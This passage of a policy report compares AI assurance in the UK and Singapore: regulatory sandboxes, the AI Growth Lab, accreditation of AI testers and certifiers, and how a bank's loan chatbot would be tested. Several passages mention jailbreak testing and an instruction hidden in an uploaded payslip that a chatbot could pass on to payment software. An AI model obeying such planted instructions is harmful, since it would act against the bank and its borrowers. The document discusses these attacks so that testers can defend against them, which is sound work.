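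The case was useful to the MHRA even without such a figure, because it showed that a regulator has to examine how people use a decision-support tool as well as how accurate the tool is. A hospital considering buying the platform would need more evidence.

Another pilot product answered clinicians' questions from a verified collection of medical sources and gave no answer when it found too little information. The MHRA wanted to know whether this design had regulatory advantages over a language model that relies only on its training. The design should reduce invented answers, but not errors in the sources.

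### The Information Commissioner's sandbox

The ICO's sandbox covers the narrower question of whether an organisation may lawfully use personal data in the way it plans. The ICO opened it for a trial phase in 2019 and chose ten organisations from 64 applicants. Applicants had to offer something innovative with a clear benefit to the public. One of the ten, the identity-checking firm Onfido, wanted to reduce bias in the facial recognition it used to compare people with their identity documents.

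Participation was free. ICO staff agreed a plan with each organisation and advised it on problems such as how to justify collecting sensitive data. Participants built and tested their own products, and the programme did not require an independent tester.

Data protection law still applied, but the ICO assured participants that it would not immediately take action if they accidentally broke a rule while developing their products. This made it safer for firms to show the regulator unfinished products. The people whose data the firms used benefited less, although they kept their legal rights.

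A participant leaving the sandbox could receive a statement that the ICO had seen no indication, in the information provided, that the product would break data protection law. For the bank's chatbot, the statement would cover only how it handled personal data, not whether its answers were accurate. The ICO also published reports on completed projects.

The ICO also contributes to other regulators' programmes. For example, it supported the AI Airlock through a referral service, because a tool that reads patients' notes raises questions about both medical safety and privacy.

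### The AI Growth Lab

None of these programmes could help a firm if legislation prohibited its product. DSIT proposed the AI Growth Lab in October 2025 for such cases. It would let selected firms use AI products in live markets while the government temporarily relaxed particular legal requirements.

DSIT's main medical example concerns X-rays and CT scans. Under the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations, identifiable, registered health professionals must take legal responsibility for each exposure and for interpreting the scan. AI software can flag a possible tumour or draft a report, but it can't issue the final report alone, however accurate it is. The Lab could suspend that requirement for a supervised trial.

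Parliament would first pass an Act giving ministers the power to create sandboxes. Ministers would then use secondary legislation, which is law made under an existing Act, to set up a sandbox, such as one for radiology, and specify which regulations it could modify. Each participating firm would receive a licence with its own restrictions, safeguards and monitoring. A licence might limit a firm's software to chest X-rays at two hospitals and require a radiologist to review a random sample of its reports.

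DSIT proposed two ways to run the sandboxes. In the first, a single Lab inside government would supervise trials in every sector, with regulators on an oversight committee. This would suit products that fall under several regulators. In the second, the regulator with the most relevant expertise would lead each sandbox, which would make more sense for a specialised field like radiology. DSIT did not give outside assessors a defined role in either model, though a licence could require a firm to hire one.

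If a trial went well, the government could make the change permanent through further secondary legislation. The firm would then not have to withdraw its product when the trial ended, and its competitors could use the new rules too. DSIT argued that this would be faster than ordinary reform, which can take years.

DSIT cited faster times to market for firms in the FCA's innovation programme as part of the evidence for sandboxes that modify statutes. The FCA can relax only its own rules, so its record is weak support for a power to suspend legislation.

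### Which protections would be off limits

Critics of such a power worry that governments will use it to remove protections that slow firms down for good reason. DSIT responded that the Act would set "red lines", rules that no sandbox could modify. It intended these to include consumer protections, safety provisions, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property rights. The Lab could also end a trial at any time, and people harmed by a product could still seek compensation under existing law.

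These safeguards are substantial, but the radiology example shows how hard the red lines would be to draw. The requirement for a responsible professional exists to protect patients, so it looks like a safety provision. If ministers could not modify any safety provision, DSIT's own example would be impossible. If they could modify this one because they expected the software to be just as safe, the red line would depend on a judgement that the trial was supposed to test. Parliament could avoid this problem by requiring a result, such as no increase in missed tumours, instead of protecting every rule that currently helps achieve it. But somebody would then have to measure the result, and a small trial could easily miss a modest increase in a rare error.

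The right to compensation may also be weaker when a sandbox relaxes the rules. A patient whose tumour the software missed could still sue for negligence, but she could not argue that the hospital broke the law by leaving the scan to software, because the sandbox would have allowed it.

A successful trial might also make the change look safer than it would be elsewhere. Hospitals that volunteer are likely to have capable staff and a strong interest in the technology, and everyone involved knows that the government is watching. A permanent change would apply to busier hospitals with less supervision. The government could extend a trial to ordinary hospitals before changing the law for all of them, though this would take longer.

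Several organisations that responded to the call for evidence accepted the idea with conditions. Responsible AI UK, a research network, welcomed efforts to make room for innovation if they came with appropriate guardrails. BILETA (2026), an association of technology law academics, wanted the Lab to require explainable AI and representative training data. It also asked for legal protection for researchers who red-team high-risk models. This would give independent testers a role, which DSIT had not done.

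The Royal Statistical Society expected the Lab to make AI "somewhat easier" to develop or adopt, but doubted that regulation was the main obstacle and listed a lack of skills and expertise among the more significant barriers (RSS, 2026). DSIT had cited a finding that 60% of businesses responding to an earlier call for evidence saw regulation as a barrier. Businesses with complaints about regulation are more likely to answer such a call, so the share among all businesses is probably lower. If the society is right, suspending rules would help a few advanced firms and do little for the many that don't know how to use AI.

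In June 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the government would publish its response to the evidence. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the insights would inform further policy (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### The advisory version, and the law at the end of 2026

Three days after that answer, the government launched the advisory AI Growth Lab, which it could set up without new legislation. Despite the similar name, this version cannot relax any rules. It began with legal services and brings together the ICO, the Legal Services Board, the Solicitors Regulation Authority and the Council for Licensed Conveyancers. A firm whose AI drafts contracts for house buyers could put its questions to all four at once, which might spare it four separate and possibly inconsistent answers.

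Law firms, technology companies and public bodies could apply between 3 August and 27 September 2026 if they were established in the UK or had a branch there. Participants receive no funding, endorsement, safe harbour or letter of comfort, according to the UK government's *AI Growth Lab*, so the terms are less protective than those the ICO offered in 2019. A participating firm's clients keep all their existing protections. The four regulators provide the support, and independent testers have no formal role.

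The power to relax rules is not yet in place. In March 2026, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes praised the idea of the Lab in the House of Lords but pointed out that it would need an Act of Parliament. He preferred a single AI bill covering every sector to several separate ones, as Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Lab* (2026) records. The government instead chose a broader bill that is not mainly about AI. The Regulating for Growth Bill, included in the King's Speech in May, would create sandbox powers for products as varied as medicines and self-steering ships.

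The same bill would strengthen regulators' duty to consider economic growth. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes the government as saying this would happen "without undermining regulators' core objectives", such as safety. Even so, a regulator under pressure to promote growth might be slower to stop a popular trial.

After the change of prime minister, Andy Burnham's government disbanded DSIT, as *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported in July, but it kept the sandbox powers and gave the bill to the business department. In guidance issued that month, *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), the UK government promises time limits, clear responsibilities and the ability to pause or stop a test if risks emerge. The guidance names the AI Growth Lab as one intended use. It omits the 2025 list of red lines and refers more generally to "maintaining standards and protections",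 so the exact limits will depend on the wording of the Act.

In September, the chancellor, John Healey, committed to having the powers "ready to deploy next year", according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026). On that timetable, the first trial under relaxed rules could begin in 2027 at the earliest. Until then, a hospital that let software issue radiology reports alone would be breaking the law, even if the software made fewer mistakes than its doctors. The government has also begun planning another sandbox, for AI agents that defend computer networks.

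## How do assessors qualify in Singapore and in the UK?

The bank in the running example has to judge which assessors are competent, whether it joins a sandbox or hires a tester on its own. Since October 2026, Singapore has accredited firms that test AI applications. The UK government decided to start with individual assessors and is doing preparatory work for an AI assurance profession. National accreditation bodies in both countries also accredit certifiers that audit AI management systems. CREST, an international non-profit for cybersecurity firms, accredits firms that attack AI systems to find their weaknesses.

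| Scheme | Who qualifies | For what work | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Tester Accreditation Programme (Singapore) | Testing firms | Technical tests of generative AI applications | AI Verify Foundation |
| ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation (Singapore) | Certifiers | Auditing AI management systems | SAC |
| ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation (UK) | Certifiers | Auditing AI management systems | UKAS |
| AI assurance profession (UK, in preparation) | Individuals | AI assurance, perhaps starting with auditing | Not yet settled |
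| Security Testing of AI (international) | Cybersecurity firms | Finding security weaknesses in AI systems | CREST |

### Singapore's scheme for testing firms

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP) on 18 May 2026, and the AI Verify Foundation launched it on 14 October. The programme will help companies that want outsiders to jailbreak their AI products (get past the safeguards) before release, according to *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), from the country's Economic Development Board.

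The headline of *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* uses "certify", as does Roy Choudhury in the article. In conformity assessment terms, the foundation accredits the firms and does not certify anything. A bank that hires an accredited firm gets a test report on its chatbot, not a certification from the firm or the foundation.

Applicants must sell a service that tests generative AI applications. A company that sells only testing software does not qualify, although it could take part in the sandbox. The stricter rule makes sense because most of the difficulty in the 2025 pilot came from deciding what to test, and software can't make that decision.

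AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, which predates the launch, divides the evaluation into a technical part and a company part. In the technical part, the foundation checks the specific testing services a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as the Starter Kit, and the firm has to support its claims with evidence. If a firm claims it can test chatbots for invented facts and data leaks, the evaluators would presumably want to see how it writes its questions, what it counts as a failure, and whether people check its model grader's decisions.

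The Starter Kit is guidance, so this check requires judgement. A firm that used 25 well-chosen prompts might be more competent than one that generated 500 variations of the same question, even though 25 is below IMDA's suggested minimum.

The company part has four components:

- **Good standing:** the firm needs a relevant track record and a commitment to business activity in Singapore.
- **Finances:** it must be financially sustainable.
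- **Operations:** it must have the staff and capacity to do the work.
- **Business scope:** the services it declares must match what it can actually do.

These checks help buyers. The bank will want its tester to return when the supplier replaces the foundation model, and a bankrupt tester cannot. But the checks favour established firms over new ones, and the commitment to Singapore has more to do with industrial policy than with competence. PRISM Eval of Paris and Guardrails AI of San Francisco both tested the airport's chatbot in the pilot, and an office in Singapore would not have improved their tests.

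The foundation planned to charge no application or accreditation fees, so that cost would not keep capable firms out. Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which a firm has to apply for renewal and meet the criteria in force at that time. That is a short term, but a method for testing chatbots can go out of date within a year.

### The first five firms

The first accredited firms are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had already tested applications in Singapore's programmes or in the Starter Kit's case studies. In May, another firm, Asenion, had also shown interest, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). It is not among the first five, possibly because it did not apply.

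Each accreditation covers specific testing competencies. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said at the launch that no firm can therefore claim to test every type of AI system. Neither AsiaOne nor Chee reports what any of the five firms is accredited to test. The firms' published work gives some idea of their experience: PwC checked a bank's draft emails, Resaro checked summaries of money-laundering alerts, and Vulcan attacked an employee assistant in Thai and English. But this experience doesn't show what their accreditations cover. A firm that is competent at attacking chatbots may know little about measuring bias in lending, so the bank should ask each candidate for its documented scope before signing a contract.

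The scope of an accreditation matters even more for agents. IMDA launched its guide to testing agents on the same day as the accreditation programme, so the first five firms had almost certainly been evaluated before the final guide came out. If the bank's chatbot can change payment dates, the bank should ask whether the accreditation covers tests of what an agent does as well as what it says.

AI Verify Foundation also warns buyers that an accredited firm's assessment covers only a defined set of risks at one point in time. It does not cover risks that emerge later, differences between deployments, or problems in connecting the application to other companies' systems. The bank's chatbot runs on another company's model, so the bank would have to write any tests of that connection into the contract. The bank is also still responsible for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

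### How a national body's accreditation differs

The Singapore Accreditation Council (SAC), the national accreditation body, runs a separate programme for certifiers that audit AI management systems. The programme began on 17 February 2025, according to SAC's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025). SAC assesses certifiers against ISO/IEC 17021-1 and its AI supplement, ISO/IEC 42006. ISO/IEC 42006 was still a final draft at the time, so SAC used the draft and committed to switching to the published version, which came out in July 2025.

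SAC and the AI Verify Foundation both use the word "accreditation", but SAC's is subject to more outside checks. As a national accreditation body, SAC has to follow ISO/IEC 17011, and its counterparts abroad review its work and recognise the results. The foundation wrote its own criteria, can revise them when it likes, and is outside that system of peer review. A British bank has no formal reason to treat an AI TAP accreditation as equivalent to anything in the UK, though it may still find the foundation's opinion useful.

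ISO/IEC 17011 also bars accreditation bodies from selling assessments or consultancy, so that they do not compete with the firms they judge or help them pass. The foundation does not sell tests, but it distributes testing software, runs the sandbox with IMDA, and may introduce accredited firms to customers. The absence of fees removes one possible conflict of interest, but the foundation also wants Singapore's testing industry to grow, which could make it reluctant to turn away a well-known firm.

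On the other hand, the foundation evaluates the tests themselves, which is closer to what the bank needs. An SAC-accredited certifier has shown that it can audit how an organisation manages AI, but its auditors may never have tested a chatbot.

SAC could in principle accredit AI testers as laboratories under ISO/IEC 17025, but it would need sound, settled methods to check them against. The testing standard that IMDA and EnterpriseSG proposed in April could eventually supply some. Until then, AI TAP is a reasonable stopgap, provided buyers know whose judgement they are relying on.

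### Why the UK started with people

The UK government set out its plans in its September 2025 assurance roadmap. It identified four barriers to a trustworthy market: uncertain service quality, a shortage of skills, assessors' limited access to information, and too little innovation in testing methods.

Assurance firms reported trouble finding people who understood all of machine learning, law, governance and standards. Research that DSIT commissioned from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, found that firms mostly train their own auditors, because outside courses are expensive and teach little that auditors can use. It also found that the skills needed depend on the job. Someone who audits the bank's approval procedures must be able to question senior managers, while someone who tests the chatbot needs deeper technical knowledge. Both should be able to judge how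 the system affects borrowers.

The UK government considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance. Professional certification or registration would apply to individuals. Process certification would apply to a method, such as a procedure for auditing bias. Accreditation would apply to whole firms, as in Singapore.

UK government officials concluded that an AI assurance profession had the greatest potential in the near term, for three main reasons. Firms could show customers that their staff were qualified, and newcomers would have a clearer route into the work. There was also existing demand, as BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, had called for a register of AI assurance professionals. The plan draws on cybersecurity, where the UK Cyber Security Council has a common standard of competence and commitment, with specialisms within it.

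They thought it was too early for the other two routes, certifying assurance processes and accrediting assurance firms. The cost of certifying a process can deter small firms, and assurance firms often combine several processes in different ways for each client. Accrediting firms would require general criteria that cover work as varied as testing chatbots, reviewing contracts and auditing management systems. Few technical standards existed to support either route.

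The last objection also applies to professional examinations, because an examiner who asks how to test a chatbot needs to know what a good answer is. The government's choice is easier to defend if the examination concentrates on subjects that change slowly, such as statistics, data protection law and professional ethics. A tester who understands sampling can still apply that knowledge when testing tools change.

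A professional body can also hold individual testers to account. If the bank's managers pressed a registered tester to leave the worst failures out of her report, she could point to a code that forbids it. If she left them out anyway, the body could remove her from its register. But under a voluntary scheme, she could still sell tests unless customers insisted on registration.

The UK government did not want to set up a regulated professional body immediately, because nobody had yet defined the skills it would examine. It suggested starting with auditing, because auditing is relatively mature and has a particular role in independent verification.

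The UK's roadmap does not cover certification of AI products. It gives no reason except that certification is outside the scope of the work, and adds that the plans would complement a product certification regime if one emerged. The roadmap probably leaves it out because there were no agreed criteria. ISO's guidance for designing such schemes was still a draft a year later. The UK's plans may eventually help the bank choose a tester, but they will not produce a mark that it can put on the chatbot.

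### The roadmap's numbers

The roadmap uses several figures to show that the market is large and its quality doubtful. Some of them are weaker than they look.

The foreword says the UK's AI assurance market has "over 524" companies, but DSIT's 2024 market analysis gave 524 as an estimate, not a minimum. The introduction cites DSIT's first analysis of the market, published in November 2024, as finding about 161 UK-based assurance firms, and does not explain the difference. No combination of the four categories in DSIT's breakdown adds up to 161. The smaller number may be based on a narrower definition.

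The market's 2024 value of £1.01 billion is its gross value added, which is the value of what the firms produced minus what they spent on goods and services from others. Both this figure and the estimate of 12,500 jobs cover the whole industry, including developers that check AI systems themselves. The government acknowledged that third-party firms are a relatively small part of the industry.

The forecast of £18.8 billion by 2035 is the most doubtful. It would require the market to grow by about 30% a year for 11 years. When DSIT published its analysis in 2024, it publicised a much lower figure of about £6.5 billion by 2035, which would require growth of about 18% a year. The roadmap's higher figure depends on barriers to AI adoption being removed, which may explain the gap. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* and *One year on* (2026), from the technology trade association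 techUK, both repeat the £18.8 billion figure, but techUK leaves out the condition.

The government cited its 38% figure for governance tools as evidence that some assurance tools on the market do not work. The figure comes from *Risky Analysis*, a 2023 report by the World Privacy Forum, an American non-profit. The Forum's researchers reviewed 18 governance tools, mostly frameworks and guidance from governments and international organisations, and found that seven mentioned, recommended or used at least one of a few methods the researchers considered faulty.

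One such method was the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American employment law. Under this rule, a selection rate for one group below 80% of another group's suggests possible discrimination. The researchers objected to using it outside that setting. If a bank approved loans for 50% of men and 41% of women, the ratio would be 82%, so a tool that relied on the rule would not flag the gap, even if the women were just as creditworthy.

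That is a fair criticism of those seven tools, and the report shows that official guidance can contain bad measures. But the researchers counted tools that merely mentioned a method, and they did not randomly sample products on sale in the UK, so the report does not support an estimate that 38% of commercial assurance tools are harmful.

### The consortium and the code of ethics

The government announced the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS leads it, with Emma McGuigan as chair and BCS's chief executive, Sharron Gunn, as vice-chair. The other core members are UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Chartered Quality Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute (which researches the social effects of data and AI), and two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and Wendy Hall. techUK leads a separate advisory group for industry.

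The members include people who know how accreditation and standards work, but several have something to gain. BCS registers professionals, so it could expect more members and more income from a new profession. When the roadmap came out, BCS welcomed it as reflecting its members' long-standing recommendations. BSI sells assurance, and UKAS accredits BSI. The Ada Lovelace Institute is the only core member that works mainly on the public interest side of the subject, although the independent experts may also take a public interest view.

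The consortium has five workstreams, each with something to deliver in the first year, so by about June 2027:

1. a framework of the skills and competencies that assurance professionals need;
2. a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registration;
3. requirements for the information that assessors should receive;
4. recommendations on data standards, and on fitting the UK's framework with those of other countries;
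5. recommendations on how the profession should grow and win formal recognition.

The code will cover behaviour, independence and accountability. BCS expects people will probably show their commitment to it by joining a professional register. Questions for the fifth workstream include whether the register will also require an examination and whether it will treat a bank's own staff differently from outside assessors.

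The third workstream could help the bank before any register exists. The government listed five kinds of information that an assessor may need: the system's intended uses and limits, its inputs and outputs, the algorithm and its parameters, the arrangements for monitoring and changing it, and its governance documents. What an assessor needs depends on the job. An auditor of the bank's procedures needs the change records but not the model's parameters, while a tester of the chatbot needs to send it questions and, preferably, see the logs. With a standard list for each kind of job, the bank could prepare the material in advance and would be less likely to hand over customer data that the assessor didn't need.

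By September 2026, work was under way on the code, the skills framework and the map of information requirements, but techUK acknowledged that the sector still had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards. Demand was growing, as investors asked for assurance evidence before committing money and insurers considered it when deciding what to cover. Andy Burnham's government had disbanded DSIT in July, a month after the consortium's launch. techUK's September account does not indicate that the work stopped, but a voluntary profession that relies on government backing could suffer if it becomes unclear who is responsible for it.

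### Money for better measurement

The roadmap promised £11 million for an AI Assurance Innovation Fund to develop new ways of finding and addressing risks, particularly from highly capable systems. The fund is much larger than the government's earlier Fairness Innovation Challenge, which split just over £500,000 among four teams working on bias audits.

The government planned to open the fund's first round in spring 2026. In September, techUK was still asking what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications", which suggests a delay. Part of the fund had already become NPL's Centre for AI Measurement. Crick explained that the centre concentrates on the technical foundations of assurance: methods, measures, tools and testing infrastructure.

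NPL specialises in metrology, the science of measurement. Two laboratories that measure the same temperature will agree, within a stated uncertainty, because they have calibrated their thermometers against a common reference. Chatbot testers have no such reference. When two of them give the same chatbot different scores, a common set of questions with known answers, or a tested way to calibrate model graders, would help the bank find out why.

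This work could matter more to the quality of assurance than the code of ethics, because even an honest, well-trained tester needs a good method. It would also give examiners and accreditation bodies something to check against. But in autumn 2026 the centre was still gathering evidence on which problems to tackle first.

### How UKAS examines a certifier

Accreditation moved faster than efforts to build the profession, although the government had placed accreditation second. When the roadmap came out, UKAS was already running a pilot for bodies that certify AI management systems. UKAS reported that month that seven of them were close to completing the pilot: Alcumus ISOQAR, BSI, Intertek, LRQA, NQA, Schellman and TÜV UK. Another 12 had applications in progress. BSI received the first accreditation in November 2025, seven months before the consortium was formed.

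BSI (2025) announced that it was the first certification body in the world that UKAS had accredited. This makes sense only for ISO/IEC 42001, because UKAS has accredited certifiers for decades. BSI already held a Dutch accreditation for the same standard.

A certifier that wants accreditation to audit the bank applies to UKAS, names the standard it wants to certify against, and sends its procedures and evidence of its staff's competence. UKAS assigns a manager and puts together a team that includes someone who knows the subject. For AI, UKAS contracted outside specialists and formed a technical advisory committee to define good certification.

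The team then visits the certifier's office, where it mainly reviews files. It might pick one client and ask how the certifier decided that the audit needed six days, why it chose those two auditors, and who reviewed their report. It also checks how the certifier protects its impartiality. If an auditor had advised the client on its AI policy a year earlier, the file should show that somebody noticed the conflict and chose another auditor.

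UKAS also watches the auditors at work, because good files don't prove that they audit well. In a witnessed audit, UKAS assessors accompany the certifier's team to a real client and observe without taking part. At the bank, the auditors might ask to see the tests from the chatbot's last update. If the bank produced a report showing 40 failures and the auditors moved on without asking what happened next, the UKAS assessors would record a finding against the certifier, not the bank, because UKAS is assessing the certifier.

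During the pilot, UKAS carried out witnessed audits in the UK, the US, China and India. UKAS accreditation can therefore cover work outside the UK, and certificates that a British bank receives from overseas suppliers may depend on it.

After the visits, UKAS gives the certifier a list of shortcomings, and the certifier must correct them and send proof. People at UKAS who took no part in the assessment then decide whether to grant accreditation. If they do, UKAS publishes a schedule that states what the accreditation covers. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) for Risk Associates Europe, a certifier in Leicester, names ISO/IEC 17021-1 as the standard the firm itself must meet and lists information security among the management systems it may certify. When UKAS issued the schedule in March 2025, the firm could truthfully call itself UKAS-accredited, but not for AI, because UKAS had not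 yet accredited anyone for AI management systems. The bank should look for ISO/IEC 42001 on the schedule rather than rely on a logo.

UKAS normally returns every year for surveillance and carries out a full reassessment in the fourth year. It can suspend, withdraw or reduce the scope of an accreditation. Surveillance includes further witnessed audits, but UKAS can attend only a small share of a busy certifier's work. If one in ten of a certifier's audits is poor and UKAS watches three at random, it has a 27% chance of seeing a poor one (1 − 0.9³). The real chance is probably lower, because auditors who know UKAS is watching will take more care. The file reviews partly make up for this, because UKAS can choose which files to check after the audits are done.

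### What auditors must know about AI

Before ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier could have sent two experienced information security auditors to examine the bank's AI management system. They would have known how to sample records and interview managers. But the records would have looked complete and the chatbot's test score excellent, so the auditors might not have noticed that staff had tuned the chatbot on the test questions.

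ISO/IEC 42006 addresses this by adding AI competence requirements to the general ones. The audit team needs to understand how AI systems work, how organisations develop and maintain them, what risks they pose to people, and which laws apply. No single auditor needs expertise in all of these areas, so a team could pair a machine learning engineer with someone who knows consumer credit. The people who review the bank's application and decide on the certificate also need relevant knowledge, so that they can judge whether the team asked the right questions.

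The standard also requires a certifier to allow enough audit time for the client's size and the complexity of its AI work, which limits how far the certifier can undercut competitors by offering a shorter audit. A bank with one chatbot needs less time than a bank with the same number of employees that also uses AI to approve loans, detect fraud and set prices.

Auditors should be able to recognise a badly designed test in the bank's records, but ISO/IEC 42006 does not require them to run tests themselves.

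### CREST's two schemes

The bank might also want specialists to attack the chatbot. Firms that do this often come from penetration testing, in which a client pays them to try to break into its computer systems. But a tester who is good at getting through a firewall may never have hidden an instruction in a payslip for a language model to read. Buyers had no independent way to check for such skills, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*.

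In August 2026, CREST introduced a standard and an accreditation called Security Testing of AI. According to *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026), the standard sets requirements for firms that test systems built on generative AI and large language models. IoT Insider adds that the testing can cover the model's instructions, the document search, the system's memory, the tools it can use and any other systems its outputs affect. For the bank, that could mean checking whether a false statement in an uploaded payslip can pass through the chatbot to the software that changes payment dates.

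A firm with this accreditation has shown that it can look for security weaknesses, but not that it can judge whether the chatbot explains early repayment correctly or discourages women from applying for loans. A bank that wanted all three checked might need two firms, or one with a broader scope.

CREST had launched another AI accreditation in July, and the two are easy to confuse. The July scheme is for cybersecurity firms that use AI in their own services, for example to look for weaknesses in a website or to draft reports. More than 50 members had begun the process when CREST opened applications. CREST assesses whether these firms use AI responsibly, so a firm could pass without having tested an AI system. If a firm tells the bank that it has "CREST accreditation for AI", the bank needs to ask which one.

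## How would one AI application be assured in each country?

Suppose the bank wants to open its chatbot to borrowers in Singapore and the UK in early 2027. As of December 2026, neither country requires it to hire an outside assessor. Its financial regulators do expect it to control the risks of AI, and they will hold it responsible for what the chatbot tells people, whoever tested it.

Suppose also that in March 2027 the chatbot tells a borrower she can repay her loan early for free. She repays it, and the bank charges her a fee of several hundred dollars or pounds.

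### In Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. The guidelines cover every financial institution and all forms of AI, but no part of them has taken effect yet. Institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* describes the 2027 requirements as oversight and risk management systems, and the 2028 requirements as life cycle controls and capability.

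The 2028 date probably matters more for the chatbot. According to Baker McKenzie, MAS's November 2025 consultation draft classed testing, independent review before launch and the management of later changes as life cycle controls. If MAS kept that classification, the chatbot could run for a year and a half before the bank has to meet the testing expectations.

The draft gives a fair idea of what to prepare. The bank would enter the chatbot in an inventory of its AI and rate the risk before and after controls, considering at least the chatbot's impact, its complexity and how far the bank relies on it. The bank relies on the chatbot less if an adviser confirms every answer than if customers act on the answers directly. A repayment calculator that only follows a fixed formula would not count as AI. The draft also calls for an independent review before launch, but the bank might not need an outside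 firm, because the independent reviewer in banking is often a colleague from a team that did not build the system.

MAS guidelines are not law, and a bank that ignores them commits no offence. But MAS considers how well a bank follows them when it judges the bank's risk, so the bank has a strong reason to comply. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists managing third-party AI risks among the key expectations. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that MAS will hold institutions accountable for the AI in their services even if another company developed, operates or provides it. The bank therefore can't answer a complaint about the fee by blaming the company that trained the foundation model.

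Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes two publications from March 2026 that can give the bank practical help. MAS published a risk management toolkit with case studies from financial firms, and the Association of Banks in Singapore published a handbook on guardrails for generative AI.

Outside assurance is optional. The bank could hire a testing firm, either privately or through the assurance sandbox. The AI Verify Foundation has accredited five such firms, but the bank could also choose one without accreditation. Sandbox participants don't have to follow the Starter Kit or use the foundation's software, although the organisers ask those who don't to explain why (AI Verify Foundation). The bank could also pay an SAC-accredited certifier to audit its AI management system. The tester would give the bank a report on the chatbot, and the certifier would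 issue a certificate if the management system passed the audit.

By default, only the bank and the tester see the scores. But MAS, as the bank's supervisor, still has its ordinary powers to inspect the bank's records, so the bank should assume that MAS may read the report.

If the chatbot can change payment dates, the bank should also look at a white paper that MAS published with financial and technology firms in July 2026. It proposes checkpoints that verify and record an AI agent's actions before the agent takes them, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026). A checkpoint could confirm that the loan belongs to the logged-in customer and that the new date is within the bank's limits. This would stop some of the errors that a tester might otherwise find in the logs. According to Tan, MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further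 guidance about agents would be useful.

The borrower with the unexpected fee would complain to the bank first. If that failed, she could go to the Financial Industry Disputes Resolution Centre, which mediates and, if necessary, adjudicates. The adjudicator's decision binds the bank if she accepts it. A test report showing 96% accuracy would not help the bank much, because the answer she received was wrong. The tester normally owes its contractual duties to the bank, so the bank could try to recover the money from it only if it had done the work badly.

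### In the UK

The FCA has written no new rules for AI. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the existing rules that apply include the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. The FCA can fine firms that break its rules.

The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes communicating in a way they can understand. Where appropriate, firms must test what they tell customers and monitor the effects. This involves more than checking facts, because the chatbot might correctly state that early repayment costs up to 58 days' interest while the borrower still doesn't know how much that is in pounds.

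Under the senior managers regime, the FCA can also act against a senior manager, including by fining her, if the bank breaks a rule in her area of responsibility and she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. A report from an outside tester is useful evidence that she took such steps, which may be the best reason for a British bank to buy one.

It is less clear how much testing would satisfy the FCA. A parliamentary committee urged the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026). The FCA's published examples of good and poor practice help a manager only if her case resembles one of them.

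The FCA is unlikely to replace this approach soon. In January 2026, it launched a review of AI in retail finance, led by Sheldon Mills, one of its executives. In the foreword to the FCA's *The Mills Review*, Mills warns against rushing to write rules and calls the outcomes-based approach behind the Consumer Duty the right basis. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says both regimes will remain unchanged, although the FCA will review the boundary of what it regulates. Firms also remain responsible for customers' outcomes when an AI system acts autonomously, according to Grant Thornton's *Embedding Consumer Duty in an AI governance framework*, so the bank has to correct the error if the chatbot moves the wrong payment.

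Mills also expects that, as AI moves from recommending actions to taking them, some of the risk will shift from harm within one firm to harm across the financial system. Testing one bank's chatbot does little to protect against that, because twenty banks could each pass a test and still make the same mistake on the same day because they all use the same foundation model.

Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes outcome of Mills Review on AI-driven change in retail financial* (2026) advises firms to focus for now on governance, accountability, consumer outcomes, resilience and contractual controls.

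A bank in the UK has less help in choosing an outside tester than it would in Singapore. It can find certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 through CertCheck, UKAS's search service, and security testers through CREST. Nobody accredits firms specifically to measure whether a loan chatbot gives accurate answers. The bank has to judge the candidates itself, for example by asking each for an old report with the client's name removed and checking whether it includes the prompts, the pass mark and the model grader's error rates.

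The bank could also apply to AI Live Testing if the FCA opens a further round. If accepted, it would get help with the trial from Advai, the FCA's technical partner, and would not have to find its own tester. But the bank's regulator would follow the trial, and the bank would get no exemption from the Consumer Duty and no approval to show customers.

The British borrower would also start by complaining to the bank. If she was unhappy with the reply, or had none within eight weeks, she could take the case for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service, whose decision binds the bank if she accepts it. This is her most practical route, because she can't sue the bank just for breaching the Consumer Duty. The outside test would again matter more to the regulator's decision about whether the bank was careless than to her claim for her money back.

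### The two systems side by side

The table covers a test of the chatbot, arranged by the bank either privately or through a sandbox. It also covers an audit where that would differ from a test.

| | Singapore | UK |
|---|---|---|
| What is tested | The chatbot, for the risks that the bank and tester choose | The same in a private test; in AI Live Testing, the chatbot in use and the bank's controls |
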